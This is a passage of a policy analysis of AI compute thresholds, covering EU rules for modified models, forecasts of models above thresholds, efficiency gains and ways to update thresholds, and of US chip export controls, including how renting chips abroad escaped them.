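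The Commission chose a fraction of the original compute because training on a given amount of data takes more compute for a larger model. Training on another trillion tokens would take about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the 405-billion-parameter model and 4.8 × 10²² for the 8-billion-parameter one. Each is 6% or 7% of the model's original compute, so the test treats the two modifiers alike. A fixed number of operations would favour companies that modify small models.

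For very large models, though, a modification can use a lot of compute and still fall below one third. A company could add 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to Llama 3.1 405B without reaching that threshold, but if it used the same compute to train a new general-purpose model from scratch, the EU would presume that model to have high-impact capabilities. The Commission expects a modification above one third to change the risks in ways the original provider couldn't reasonably foresee, which implies that the provider can foresee how smaller modifications change them. That is hard to believe when another company has downloaded the model and trained it with that much additional compute. Because the test is only indicative, the Commission could still treat such a company as a provider, but it would have to show that the change was significant.

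If a modifier can't be expected to know how much compute the original developer used and can't estimate it, the Commission uses the relevant threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, the modifier then becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. For other models, the cutoff is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²².

The fallback is usually stricter than the normal test. If Meta had not published its training compute and no one could estimate it, a company that added 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to the 405-billion-parameter model would exceed the fallback threshold. Meta did publish a figure, and the added compute is well below one third of it. An original developer that keeps its compute secret can therefore subject its customers to duties they would otherwise avoid. For an open model, the modifier can count the parameters itself, so it needs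 only the number of training tokens to estimate the compute.

A modifier that becomes a provider must document only its own changes and new training data. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the EU presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and assess and reduce that risk.

The test also depends on who modified the model. A developer's own later training never makes it a downstream modifier. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service, the Commission decides case by case, and it suggests that control over the model's parameters may be an important factor. The test is harder to apply when several companies modify the same model in turn. If three unrelated companies each added 30% of the original compute, together they would add 90%, but none would pass one third of the original total. The Commission could call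 the final model significantly different, but it would have to decide which of the three companies was its provider.

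## Keeping a compute threshold current

Even when developers count their compute correctly, a fixed threshold can stop covering the models its drafters had in mind. As companies spend more on training, more models cross the threshold, including many that are far from the frontier. As training becomes more efficient, developers can build models below the threshold that would once have needed far more compute. These trends don't cancel out, because the threshold ends up covering models that may not need attention while missing others that do.

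### More models above the line

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence. At that rate, frontier models in two years will use about 25 times as much training compute as today's.

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many released models will pass each threshold by the end of 2028. They start from the total compute used for AI, which they expect to grow by a factor of about 4.1 each year. That figure is a weighted average that gives three-quarters of the weight to another researcher's forecast of 3.4 and one-quarter to the 6.3-fold yearly growth in training compute between 2017 and 2023. They assume developers will use 40% of the total to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

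The program divides each year's training compute among models using the pattern in Epoch AI's records of 296 notable models from 2017 to 2023. In that pattern, about 90% of a year's training compute goes to models within a factor of ten of the largest, and about 9% goes to models within the next factor of ten. The largest model takes between 5% and 50% of the year's total. The program draws model sizes at random until the compute runs out, and repeats this 1,000 times. The table gives the median number of models and the range that contains 90% of the results.

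| End of year | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Above 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

In the median forecast, the number of models above the EU's threshold rises by 22 in 2025 and by 48 in 2028, so the regulator's workload grows faster each year. Many of the new models will be unremarkable by then. The forecast has three models above 10²⁸ FLOP by the end of 2028, so a model at the EU's threshold will have used less than a thousandth of the compute of the largest.

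The ranges are wide and may still be too narrow. Epoch AI's records leave out obscure models, and if smaller models take a much bigger share of compute than the records show, the median 2028 count for the 10²⁵ threshold rises to 359. When Kumar and Manning checked their method against 2020 to 2023, every observed count fell within the 90% range, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because they had fitted the method to data from the same years.

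Later counts don't settle whether the forecast is right either. Kumar and Manning report that about 30 models had already passed 10²⁵ by April 2025, so the "more than 30" that Tech Jacks Solutions reported for May 2026 was probably out of date. In mid-2026, Crowell & Moring mentioned a "handful" of models above 10²⁶, which is fewer than forecast. The forecast may be too high, or developers may not be disclosing their compute.

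### More capable models below it

Researchers commonly estimate that training efficiency improves enough each year to cut the compute needed to reach the same ability about threefold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of roughly that size. Epoch AI estimates that the requirement halves every eight months, or falls 2.8-fold a year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guesses that the yearly reduction is about fourfold, and a study of open models puts it at about threefold.

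Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrive at sixfold. They first place 179 models on a single scale of ability, using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then assume that ability rises with the logarithm of training compute:

ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain from compute alone, and b reflects everything else, such as better methods and data. To estimate k, they compare models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama family, because Meta trained each generation in the same way. The average is 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives the yearly fall in the compute needed:

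e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The answer depends heavily on k. Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold fall, and Llama 3.1 gives a twentyfold fall. The full range is from no fall to a fiftyfold fall.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the highest estimate, 16- to 60-fold a year. MIRI fitted a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given ability with the least training compute, and included the effects of later training. The table shows what each rate would mean for an ability level that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to reach today.

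| Estimate | Yearly fall | Compute needed after two years | Share of the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common estimate | 3-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 11% |
| Ho and colleagues, central | 6-fold | 2.8 × 10²³ | 2.8% |
| Ho and colleagues, full range | 1- to 50-fold | 10²⁵ to 4 × 10²¹ | 100% to 0.04% |
| MIRI, low | 16-fold | 3.9 × 10²² | 0.4% |
| MIRI, high | 60-fold | 2.8 × 10²¹ | 0.03% |

The top rate is hard to believe for training from scratch. It implies that in two years a developer could match today's threshold model with about $1,900 of compute, at Heim and Koessler's assumed price of $7 million for 10²⁵ FLOP. Newer models may also look better than they are because their developers tuned them to popular benchmarks, and many use more compute when they answer. But even the threefold rate is a problem for the EU, because after two years a developer could match today's threshold model with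 about a tenth of the threshold compute.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten, and that most of the gain may come from better data rather than better algorithms.

A single yearly rate may be the wrong way to describe algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the gains depend on the scale of training. An earlier estimate put the total gain over a decade at 22,000-fold, but for runs of about 10¹⁶ FLOP it could be as little as 20-fold. At 2023 levels of compute, 72% of the measured gain, on a logarithmic scale, came from a single change of architecture, from LSTM networks to the transformer. If progress comes in jumps like that, a legislature can't expect a yearly correction written into law to stay accurate.

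### The shift away from pre-training

Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting scores 2.65. With unchanged methods, a gain that large would have required much more compute:

e^(0.56 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 28 times as much

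The figure of 28 is rough because it depends on the same uncertain k, but OpenAI clearly got the improvement from something other than a larger training run. Ho and colleagues note that every model in their data that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, like OpenAI's o1.

The EU and the American states count the reinforcement learning that produces such models, so a developer that does more of it still moves towards the threshold. But reinforcement learning may add more ability per operation than pre-training does, especially in subjects such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer. It also lets a company start from someone else's finished model. *Thomson* (2026), a report on adapting frontier models for "sovereign AI", puts the compute for adapting its larger model at about 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, under 5% of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Further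 pre-training and one stage of reinforcement learning account for 85% of that total, which excludes the original developer's compute.

More compute at inference can also raise a model's performance, and no training count includes it. Suppose a model solves a task in 5% of attempts, the attempts are independent, and a program can recognise a correct solution. With 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is:

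1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

The user has paid for 100 times as much inference, and the model's parameters haven't changed. Real attempts are rarely fully independent, so the gain is usually smaller, but a regulator can no longer assume that the developer fixed a model's ability during training.

The threshold is weakest against distillation, because the Commission does not count the compute used to train the larger model toward the small model's total. A legislature could make distillation a trigger by itself, as New York did in the first version of its law. *Beyond FLOPs* (Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn) describes an Arizona bill, HB 4098, with the same combination of compute, cost and distillation criteria. A distillation trigger covers weak small models as well as capable ones.

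In January 2025, Caputo argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that pre-training might be running out of data, since one estimate put the world's stock of text at about 300 trillion tokens and leading models already used around 15 trillion. If frontier ability came from other methods, more companies could reach it, and officials could no longer rely on knowing the few leaders by name. Leading developers have since kept enlarging their training runs, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest have probably exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. Pre-training has not ended, but it now explains less of the difference between successive models.

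### Duties at the time of use

In September 2026 Ansari compared the AI Act, the revoked US executive order and an emerging UK code, and found that none attaches an obligation to inference. The definitions in the three American state laws, which Ansari didn't compare, also count only training. The gap is mainly in what triggers the duties, since the duties themselves can cover a model's use. Once a model is above the EU's threshold, for example, its provider must report serious incidents, which happen while people are using the model.

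Ansari assesses twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference, and finds that companies already run the technology behind fifteen of them. Cloud services count the tokens each request uses, including the hidden ones a model produces while reasoning. They identify account holders, limit how fast a customer can send requests, filter outputs and cut customers off. They built most of this for billing and preventing abuse, and Ansari cautions that it may not meet a regulator's standard of proof. The ratings are mostly one person's judgement, though a second rater checked seven of the twenty for readiness.

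How well the measures work depends on who is trying to get round them. Ansari rates thirteen of the twenty as adequate against a user with few resources, but only three against a state-backed user. Someone who can retrain a model may remove its built-in refusals, though outside controls such as rate limits can remain in place. None of the measures is adequate against a state-backed operator running the model on its own machines. If a user has downloaded the model to a private computer, no cloud service is involved.

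A regulator also can't tell from the measures which models need them. A threshold for total inference compute would be a poor guide, because it would cover every popular chatbot but miss a single very long attempt at a cyberattack. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP to produce each token. If a typical request takes 50,000 tokens, it uses 10¹⁶ FLOP. A service with 100 million such requests a day reaches 10²⁵ FLOP in ten days, while a single task that runs to a billion tokens uses only 2 × 10²⁰.

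A threshold per task would match the danger more closely, but many long tasks are harmless, and an official can't distinguish them from dangerous ones by their compute. Ansari adds that any such threshold would become outdated, as a training threshold does, because efficiency gains reduce the compute a given task needs. Monitoring individual requests also raises harder privacy questions, since it resembles surveillance of communications more than financial reporting.

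A government that wanted to restrict inference everywhere would also have to supervise very small clusters. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Duties on commercial services are still worth having for models already known to be dangerous, and Ansari himself would keep training thresholds as an initial screen.

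### How much a first filter can miss

A supporter of compute thresholds can accept nearly all of this. The filter is meant to identify frontier developers for the regulator, so it needs to catch only one large model from each. A company that wants the best model will usually still want a lot of compute, because it can apply more efficient methods at greater scale. In the equation of Ho and colleagues, ten times more compute with the same methods adds 0.39 to a model's ability, about two-thirds of the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

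This is a good defence of using compute to find companies. The approach works for safety only if the regulator can then ask about a company's smaller models, and the state laws help little with this because their framework duties don't extend to models below 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic took a similar view when it endorsed California's law, calling 10²⁶ "an acceptable starting point" but warning that some powerful models might not be covered, as Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn report.

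The defence of the threshold would fail if companies with no model above it repeatedly matched the leaders in tests of dangerous abilities. One case would be a reason to designate that model, but several in a year, from unrelated companies, would show that the threshold no longer identifies the leading companies. OpenAI's o1-mini doesn't count, because OpenAI also had much larger models.

The threshold would also fail if the leading developers' best models fell below it. GPT-5 makes that conceivable for the American threshold, which is close to the size of the largest runs, and less so for the EU's. A regulator could check once a year by asking the ten developers with the best results in its own tests for the training compute of their largest models. The tests would have to let models use plenty of compute at inference, or they would miss the models that give reason to doubt the threshold.

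### Ways to update the rule

A regulator first has to decide whether the threshold should rise or fall. If the aim is to examine the newest and least understood models, it should rise with the largest training runs. At fivefold growth a year, 10²⁵ becomes 2.5 × 10²⁶ after two years. If the aim is to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability, the threshold should fall as efficiency improves. At a threefold improvement a year, it falls to 1.1 × 10²⁴ over the same period, so the two thresholds differ by a factor of more than 200.

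Barnett wants the threshold to fall because he is considering a ban on training dangerous models, and a ban fails if someone can train one below the limit. Under a law that requires testing and reporting, a lower threshold would cover many ordinary models. In the data Kumar and Manning used, 4 notable models were above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2023, 19 were above 10²⁴ and 54 were above 10²³. Raising the threshold keeps the workload manageable but misses more of the efficient models, so a regulator that raises it needs another way to cover them.

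| Repair | Gain | Cost in legal certainty | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let an agency change the number | Quicker than a new statute | Moderate: the current number is clear, the next one isn't | The EU has the power; its threshold was still 10²⁵ in late November 2026 |
| Schedule a review | Makes someone examine the evidence by a set date | Low: the number stays until lawmakers change it | California's review is due by 1 January 2027 |
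| Tie the threshold to the largest training run | Keeps the number of covered models fairly steady | High: a developer's status depends on its rivals | The AI Act and the three state laws all use fixed numbers |
| Add a capability trigger | Reaches capable models with little training compute | High unless the law names the tests | The Commission can designate models below 10²⁵ |
| Add a company-size trigger | Reaches a leading developer's smaller models | Low, if accounts show who qualifies | The states use revenue only to add duties for developers already above 10²⁶ |

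Article 51(3) of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission amend the threshold by a delegated act, which changes details of a law without requiring a full new one. Caputo reads the article as a duty to keep the criteria up to date. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the article contains no formula for doing so, and cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ and review it periodically. On Kumar and Manning's median forecast, that increase would cut the number of models above the threshold at the end of 2028 from 165 to 81. The presumption would no longer cover models between the old and new thresholds, including Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, though the Commission could still designate any of them.

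California's Department of Technology must assess whether the definition of a frontier model reflects technological developments, the scientific literature and accepted standards. But the compute threshold is written into the statute, so only the legislature can change it. This gives developers plenty of warning, but the threshold may stay in force after everyone involved knows it is out of date. A better version would let the department adopt the review's recommendation after a fixed notice period, perhaps six months, so that a training run already under way didn't change status halfway through.

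Kumar and Manning describe how a relative threshold might work. Every three months, the regulator would look up the largest model trained so far, and the rule would cover any model trained in the next three months with at least a tenth as much compute. They forecast that this rule would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% range of 6 to 35. A cutoff of about a third of the largest model's compute would cover 6 to 8 a year.

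The steady count is attractive to an agency with a fixed budget, but the rule can produce odd results. If the largest run so far used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold is 5 × 10²⁵. If one company then trains a model with 5 × 10²⁷, the threshold rises tenfold, and a rival's next model at 10²⁶ is no longer covered. The regulator would also need an accurate figure for the largest run, which the developer may regard as a trade secret, and would have to publish enough for other developers to know whether their models were covered. Kumar and Manning say the choice depends on whether risk comes from a model's absolute compute or from its position relative to the frontier.

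A separate limit on post-training would address part of the problem more directly. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares the limits in several proposed international agreements, one of which would prohibit more than 10²³ FLOP of post-training and more than 10²⁴ FLOP of training overall. A domestic law could require developers to report training above such a limit instead of banning it. Developers would then need a firm definition of where pre-training ends, which is getting harder to provide as they mix the stages.

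Lawmakers can also attach different duties to different compute thresholds. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe a US Treasury rule on investment in Chinese AI companies that requires notification of certain deals involving models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and prohibits certain deals above 10²⁵, or above 10²⁴ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A safety law could require a short notification at a low threshold and an audit only at a higher one. The low threshold could then stay unchanged for years, since an extra notification takes little work, while the agency raised the higher one to keep audits within its staff's capacity.

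For a safety law, a scheduled review that can change the compute threshold, combined with a capability trigger, seems better than a relative threshold. Developers would know the threshold in advance, and the regulator could still act on a capable model below it. The capability trigger should also cover models that fall below the threshold when it is raised, so that any with known dangerous abilities keep their safeguards.

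## Chip thresholds, and why rented compute escaped them

A government that wants to hold back a rival's AI industry can restrict chips instead of models. The United States has done this since October 2022, when BIS began to require a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China. An exporter can tell from a chip's specifications whether it meets the threshold, without estimating anyone's training run. US rules also apply to many chips made abroad with American technology, which matters because most leading AI chips are made in Taiwan. The rules controlled who received a chip, but until November 2026 they didn't clearly control who used it remotely.

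### How BIS rates a chip

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak rate, in trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

BIS counts a multiplication and the addition that goes with it as two operations. It uses the highest rate the chip could reach in theory, and ignores the faster rates that manufacturers advertise for data in which the chip can skip the zeros. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. For Nvidia's H100:

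1,979 × 8 bits = 15,832

989 × 16 bits = 15,824

The rating is almost the same either way, because the shorter bit length offsets the higher speed.

The second measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processing silicon in square millimetres. Only silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors counts. The H100 has about 814 mm², so its density is about 19.4.

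Density matters because a buyer can make up for weaker chips by buying more of them. Suppose a chip has a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 300 mm², which gives it a density of 6.7. Three of them provide a total TPP of 6,000, and they are efficient enough to be worth combining. An older design might need 800 mm² for the same TPP, which gives it a density of only 2.5, and a cluster of such chips would cost far more in silicon and electricity.

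BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set the levels below. BIS still used the two categories, 3A090.a and 3A090.b, in its 2026 documents.

| Type of chip | Level | Effect on exports to China under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre chip, 3A090.a | TPP of at least 4,800; or TPP of at least 1,600 and density of at least 5.92 | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| Data-centre chip, 3A090.b | TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 and density from 1.6 to below 5.92; or TPP of at least 1,600 and density from 3.2 to below 5.92 | Exporter notifies BIS, which has 25 days to object |
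| Other chip, such as one for gaming | TPP of at least 4,800 | Exporter notifies BIS, as above |
| Other chip | TPP below 4,800 | Outside this control |

### Chips built just under the limit

The 2022 rule, which had no density test, covered a chip only if it had a processing score equivalent to a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. Nvidia's A100, with a TPP of 4,992 and a connection speed of 600 GB/s, narrowly met both conditions.

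Nvidia then began selling the A800 in China. It had the A100's processing power but a connection speed of 400 GB/s, so it needed no licence. The H800 was a similarly modified H100. Slower connections make it harder to train one model across many chips, but engineers can partly compensate by arranging the work so the chips exchange less data. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

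In 2023 BIS acknowledged that some chips outside its controls could train AI models nearly as well as controlled ones. It dropped connection speed as a criterion and added performance density (National Law Review, 2023). It also required notification for chips just below the new limits, which Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) calls a "gray zone".

The table applies both rules to five Nvidia data-centre chips, using their published speeds and approximate areas.

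| Chip | TPP | Density | Licence for China under the 2022 rule? | Under the 2023 levels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Not yet on sale | No |

Nvidia introduced the H20 after the 2023 revision, with TPP and density just under the new limits of 2,400 and 3.2. It had only 15% of the H100's TPP but could read data from its memory faster than the H100. That makes it poor for training but much better for inference, because a chip has to read a model's parameters from memory repeatedly as it produces an answer. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence, then allowed sales again that summer.

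Nvidia broke no rule by doing this. It was offering the A800 about a month after the October 2022 rule, and reports of the H20 appeared within weeks of the October 2023 revision. A published limit stays fixed until the agency rewrites it, which took BIS about a year after the A800 appeared. A threshold with several measures is harder to design around, but the H20 shows it still isn't very hard if the measures leave out something buyers value.

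### The January 2026 rule for China

In January 2026 BIS relaxed its licensing policy for some chips well above the 2023 levels. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), exporters still need a licence to send these chips to China or Macau, but officials now consider each application on its merits instead of presuming refusal. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth, the rate at which it exchanges data with its memory, is below 6,500 GB/s.

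The rule names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. According to their makers' specifications, the H200 has a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s, and the MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. BIS appears to have set both ceilings just above an existing product, as legislators did with compute thresholds. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chip, the B200, has a TPP of about 36,000 and a bandwidth of 8,000 GB/s, so it exceeds both ceilings.

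The bandwidth ceiling covers memory speed, which affects inference but which TPP doesn't measure. If a model's parameters take up 100 gigabytes, an H200 can read them all about 48 times a second. For a single user, that limits an ordinary model to about 48 tokens a second, however fast the chip can calculate.

Applicants must also show that sales to China won't delay American orders or take factory capacity away from chips for American customers. The aggregate TPP of a product shipped to China and Macau can't exceed half the aggregate TPP of the same product shipped to customers in the United States. If American customers had received H200s with an aggregate TPP of 1 billion, for example, the limit for China and Macau would be 500 million, or about 31,600 chips. A chip sold only in China, like the H20, would have a limit of zero, so a company couldn't export it by this route.

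An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment to confirm the chips' specifications. The applicant must also list any customers who will use the chips remotely from China or seven other places, including Russia and Iran, and any companies based in those places that will use them remotely from elsewhere. A recipient that rents out the chips needs BIS's agreement before passing models trained on them to users whom the applicant didn't disclose. BIS could impose these conditions on remote use because the chips already needed a licence.

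The relaxation covers only exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for chips sent on from other countries and for Chinese companies' operations abroad. A Beijing company's application for H200s in Beijing can therefore be considered on its merits, but its subsidiary in Singapore should expect a refusal for the same chips.

### The headquarters test

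The Singapore subsidiary needs a licence because of a test BIS introduced in 2023. Before then, a Chinese company could often avoid the controls by having a foreign subsidiary buy the chips. The 2023 revision extended the licence requirement to 43 countries, by Mondaq's count, but not to Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia, so local companies there could still buy H100s without a licence.

For those countries and the rest of the world, BIS added a test based on the customer's ownership. Since 17 November 2023, an exporter has needed a licence to send controlled chips anywhere if it knows they are destined for a company headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, or for one whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. Under US export rules, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller can't avoid the test by declining to ask obvious questions.

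If a Beijing company sets up a subsidiary in Malaysia to buy 1,000 H100s for a data centre there, the seller needs a licence and will probably not get one. If a Malaysian-owned company buys the same chips for the same building, the test doesn't apply to it as a buyer. The case is harder if the Malaysian company then rents all of the chips to the Beijing company.

BIS explained that, without the test, Chinese companies might set up cloud services in other countries and continue to train their models there. It gave a Chinese-headquartered cloud provider outside China as an example of a target. That explanation concerned Chinese ownership of the data centre and didn't clearly cover a foreign-owned data centre with Chinese customers.

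In January 2025, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that moved the test for the most powerful chips to another part of the regulations. BIS soon declined to enforce the rule, and exporters asked whether the test had lapsed with it. In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, BIS answered that the requirement still applied everywhere outside the United States.

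The guidance also allowed "bona fide" data-centre operators to keep using and servicing chips they already had, until further notice. Rosenbaum and Levitt point out in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that BIS didn't define the term. They advise sellers to check where a customer's ultimate parent is based, even if the customer is elsewhere. The guidance dealt with chips for Chinese-owned companies and did not mention renting.

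### Why renting was not an export

BIS addressed rented computing long before AI chips became a security concern. In 2008 a company asked whether export rules applied to a business that let customers run programs on its computers over the internet. BIS (2009) replied that the service of supplying computing capacity was not subject to the rules, because the provider wasn't shipping or transmitting any commodity, software or technology to the user.

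The provider could still be exporting if it sent the customer controlled software or technical instructions. But it did not become the exporter of whatever the customer produced on the machines, because the customer got the main benefit. Because the service was outside the rules, the provider also didn't have to ask about the customer's nationality. Exceptions covered, for example, a provider that knew its service would directly assist work on missiles or on chemical or biological weapons, and Treasury sanctions could apply separately. According to DeButts (2014), BIS had issued three opinions taking this position by the end of 2014.

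The 2009 opinion described a service very different from AI training. Customers used loosely connected machines, and the provider couldn't see what they were running. A company that rents 2,000 identified chips to one customer for months knows much more than that provider did. But BIS based its opinion on the fact that nothing had been shipped to the user, and nothing is shipped to an AI company that rents chips either.

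The opinion also shows that BIS could restrict remote use by attaching a condition to the hardware. At the time, exporters could ship some computers without a licence if nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria didn't use them, in person or over a network. BIS said this condition still applied when the buyer used the computers to provide a cloud service, except where it was impossible to tell which machines a customer was using. BIS could have put a similar condition on AI chips in 2023, although it would first have had to create a licence requirement for countries where none existed.

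BIS knew about the gap by then. The 2023 rule cited public reports that Chinese companies were using controlled chips in data centres outside China, and asked cloud providers to comment on possible further rules, including customer checks. BIS later supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend export controls to remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) infers that BIS thought it needed a change in the law. But in November 2026, BIS said the headquarters test had covered such rentals since 2023.

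### Renting, buying abroad and smuggling

News reports often describe three different arrangements as ways around the chip controls. They have different legal consequences.

| Arrangement | Where are the chips? | Who controls them? | Position before November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company rents chips from a foreign-owned data centre | Outside China | The foreign operator | Apparently lawful |
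| A Chinese company's foreign subsidiary buys chips | Outside China | The Chinese company | Licence needed since November 2023 |
| Someone secretly sends controlled chips to China | In China | The buyer in China | Unlawful without a licence |

Osawa and Holmes reported in *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips* that Google and Microsoft offered Chinese customers Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, as did many smaller providers. Demand also moved to China's neighbours. According to National Law Review, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the ten largest importers of advanced AI chips. Import figures don't distinguish chips that served Chinese renters from those that served other customers or went on to China illegally.

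The best-documented rental involves INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health. The Wire China's *The Daily Roundup* (2025) lists the original Wall Street Journal investigation, from November 2025. According to PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia*, Nvidia sold Blackwell chips to Aivres, a server manufacturer in Silicon Valley. Aivres then sold 32 server racks, each holding 72 of the chips (2,304 in total), to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million.

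Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* reports that a company in Jakarta operated the chips and that INF Tech had access to them. The Wire China also places the chips in Indonesia. This is therefore a case of renting, which PC Gamer confuses with smuggling when it describes the chips as making their way to China.

This was a substantial cluster. Each chip can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second. At 40% utilisation, the time to reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold would be:

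10²⁵ FLOP ÷ (2,304 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.4) ≈ 4.3 million seconds, or 50 days

There is no evidence that INF Tech trained a model of that size, but a start-up that was not allowed to buy any of these chips could rent enough of them to do so in under two months.

Tom's Hardware reports that lawyers told the Journal the arrangement was legal. Indosat was not a Chinese company, and the chips stayed in Indonesia. Inspur, a Chinese company on a US trade blacklist, owned a third of Aivres's parent, but that stake doesn't by itself make it the ultimate parent. Fudzilla's *China taps Nvidia kit through a maze of middlemen*, a weaker source, reports that Indosat bought the racks only after Aivres had lined up INF Tech as the customer. If so, the seller knew from the start who would use the chips. The 2023 rule didn't settle whether chips count as "destined for" a Chinese company that uses them but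 doesn't receive them.

The evidence about ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, is thinner. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Blackwell B200 Chips Are Reportedly Accessible to China's ByteDance* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the company was working with a Malaysian cloud provider to use B200 chips. On the usual reading of the rules at the time, this was lawful if the provider was independent and kept control of the chips. If the provider's parent company had been Chinese, the seller would have needed a licence to supply it.

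Tencent, another large Chinese technology company, reportedly did much the same in Japan, using B200 chips near Osaka that belonged to the Japanese company Datasection (Benzinga, 2025, citing the Financial Times). The customer doesn't need a fast connection to the data centre. In June 2025 Fortune (2025) reported that Malaysia was checking a Wall Street Journal account of Chinese engineers who had flown in with hard drives full of training data. According to that account, they planned to build models on Nvidia chips already in Malaysia and take the models home.

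**Megaspeed.** The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* describes Singapore-based Megaspeed International as a supplier of computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. Renting out this computing power was apparently lawful before November 2026, if Megaspeed had bought its chips lawfully. Investigators are separately looking into whether it diverted advanced Nvidia chips to China, which would have been illegal without a licence.

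The US Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month. Commerce agents and Singapore police inspected Megaspeed's sites, and the Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Singapore has examined whether someone falsely declared Malaysia as the destination of servers that later went elsewhere, and Malaysia is looking into whether chips were re-exported. As of mid-November 2026, none of these investigations had led to a finding of guilt.

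Megaspeed shows why the distinction is hard to enforce. A company that rents to Chinese customers and a smuggler who needs a plausible destination both have good reason to buy thousands of chips in Malaysia. A regulator can tell them apart only by checking that the chips are still there.

### The case for leaving rental open

The commercial argument is that Chinese customers will pay for computing power and American companies may as well earn the money. Indosat's $100 million order went through an American server manufacturer and included Nvidia's most advanced chips. But this argument is weaker when chips are scarce, because the seller could have sold the same chips to someone else. BIS's supply conditions in January 2026 suggest it was worried about this.

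A better argument is that a provider can monitor its customers and cut them off, a point Heim and colleagues make for cloud oversight in general. If relations with China got much worse, a provider could end its Chinese contracts in a day, whereas chips already in China would keep running for years. Renting may also reduce smuggling. National Law Review suggests there is little reason to divert chips to China when people can apparently supply it with the same computing power legally from abroad.

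Before November 2026, though, the American government got little of this benefit. A provider in Jakarta or Kuala Lumpur might know that its customer was Chinese, but BIS's advice did not require it to ask, or to report the answer to Washington. The power to cut off a customer belonged to the provider, which wanted to keep the business. Cutting off a customer also comes too late if the model is finished, since the customer may already have copied the parameters to its own computers.

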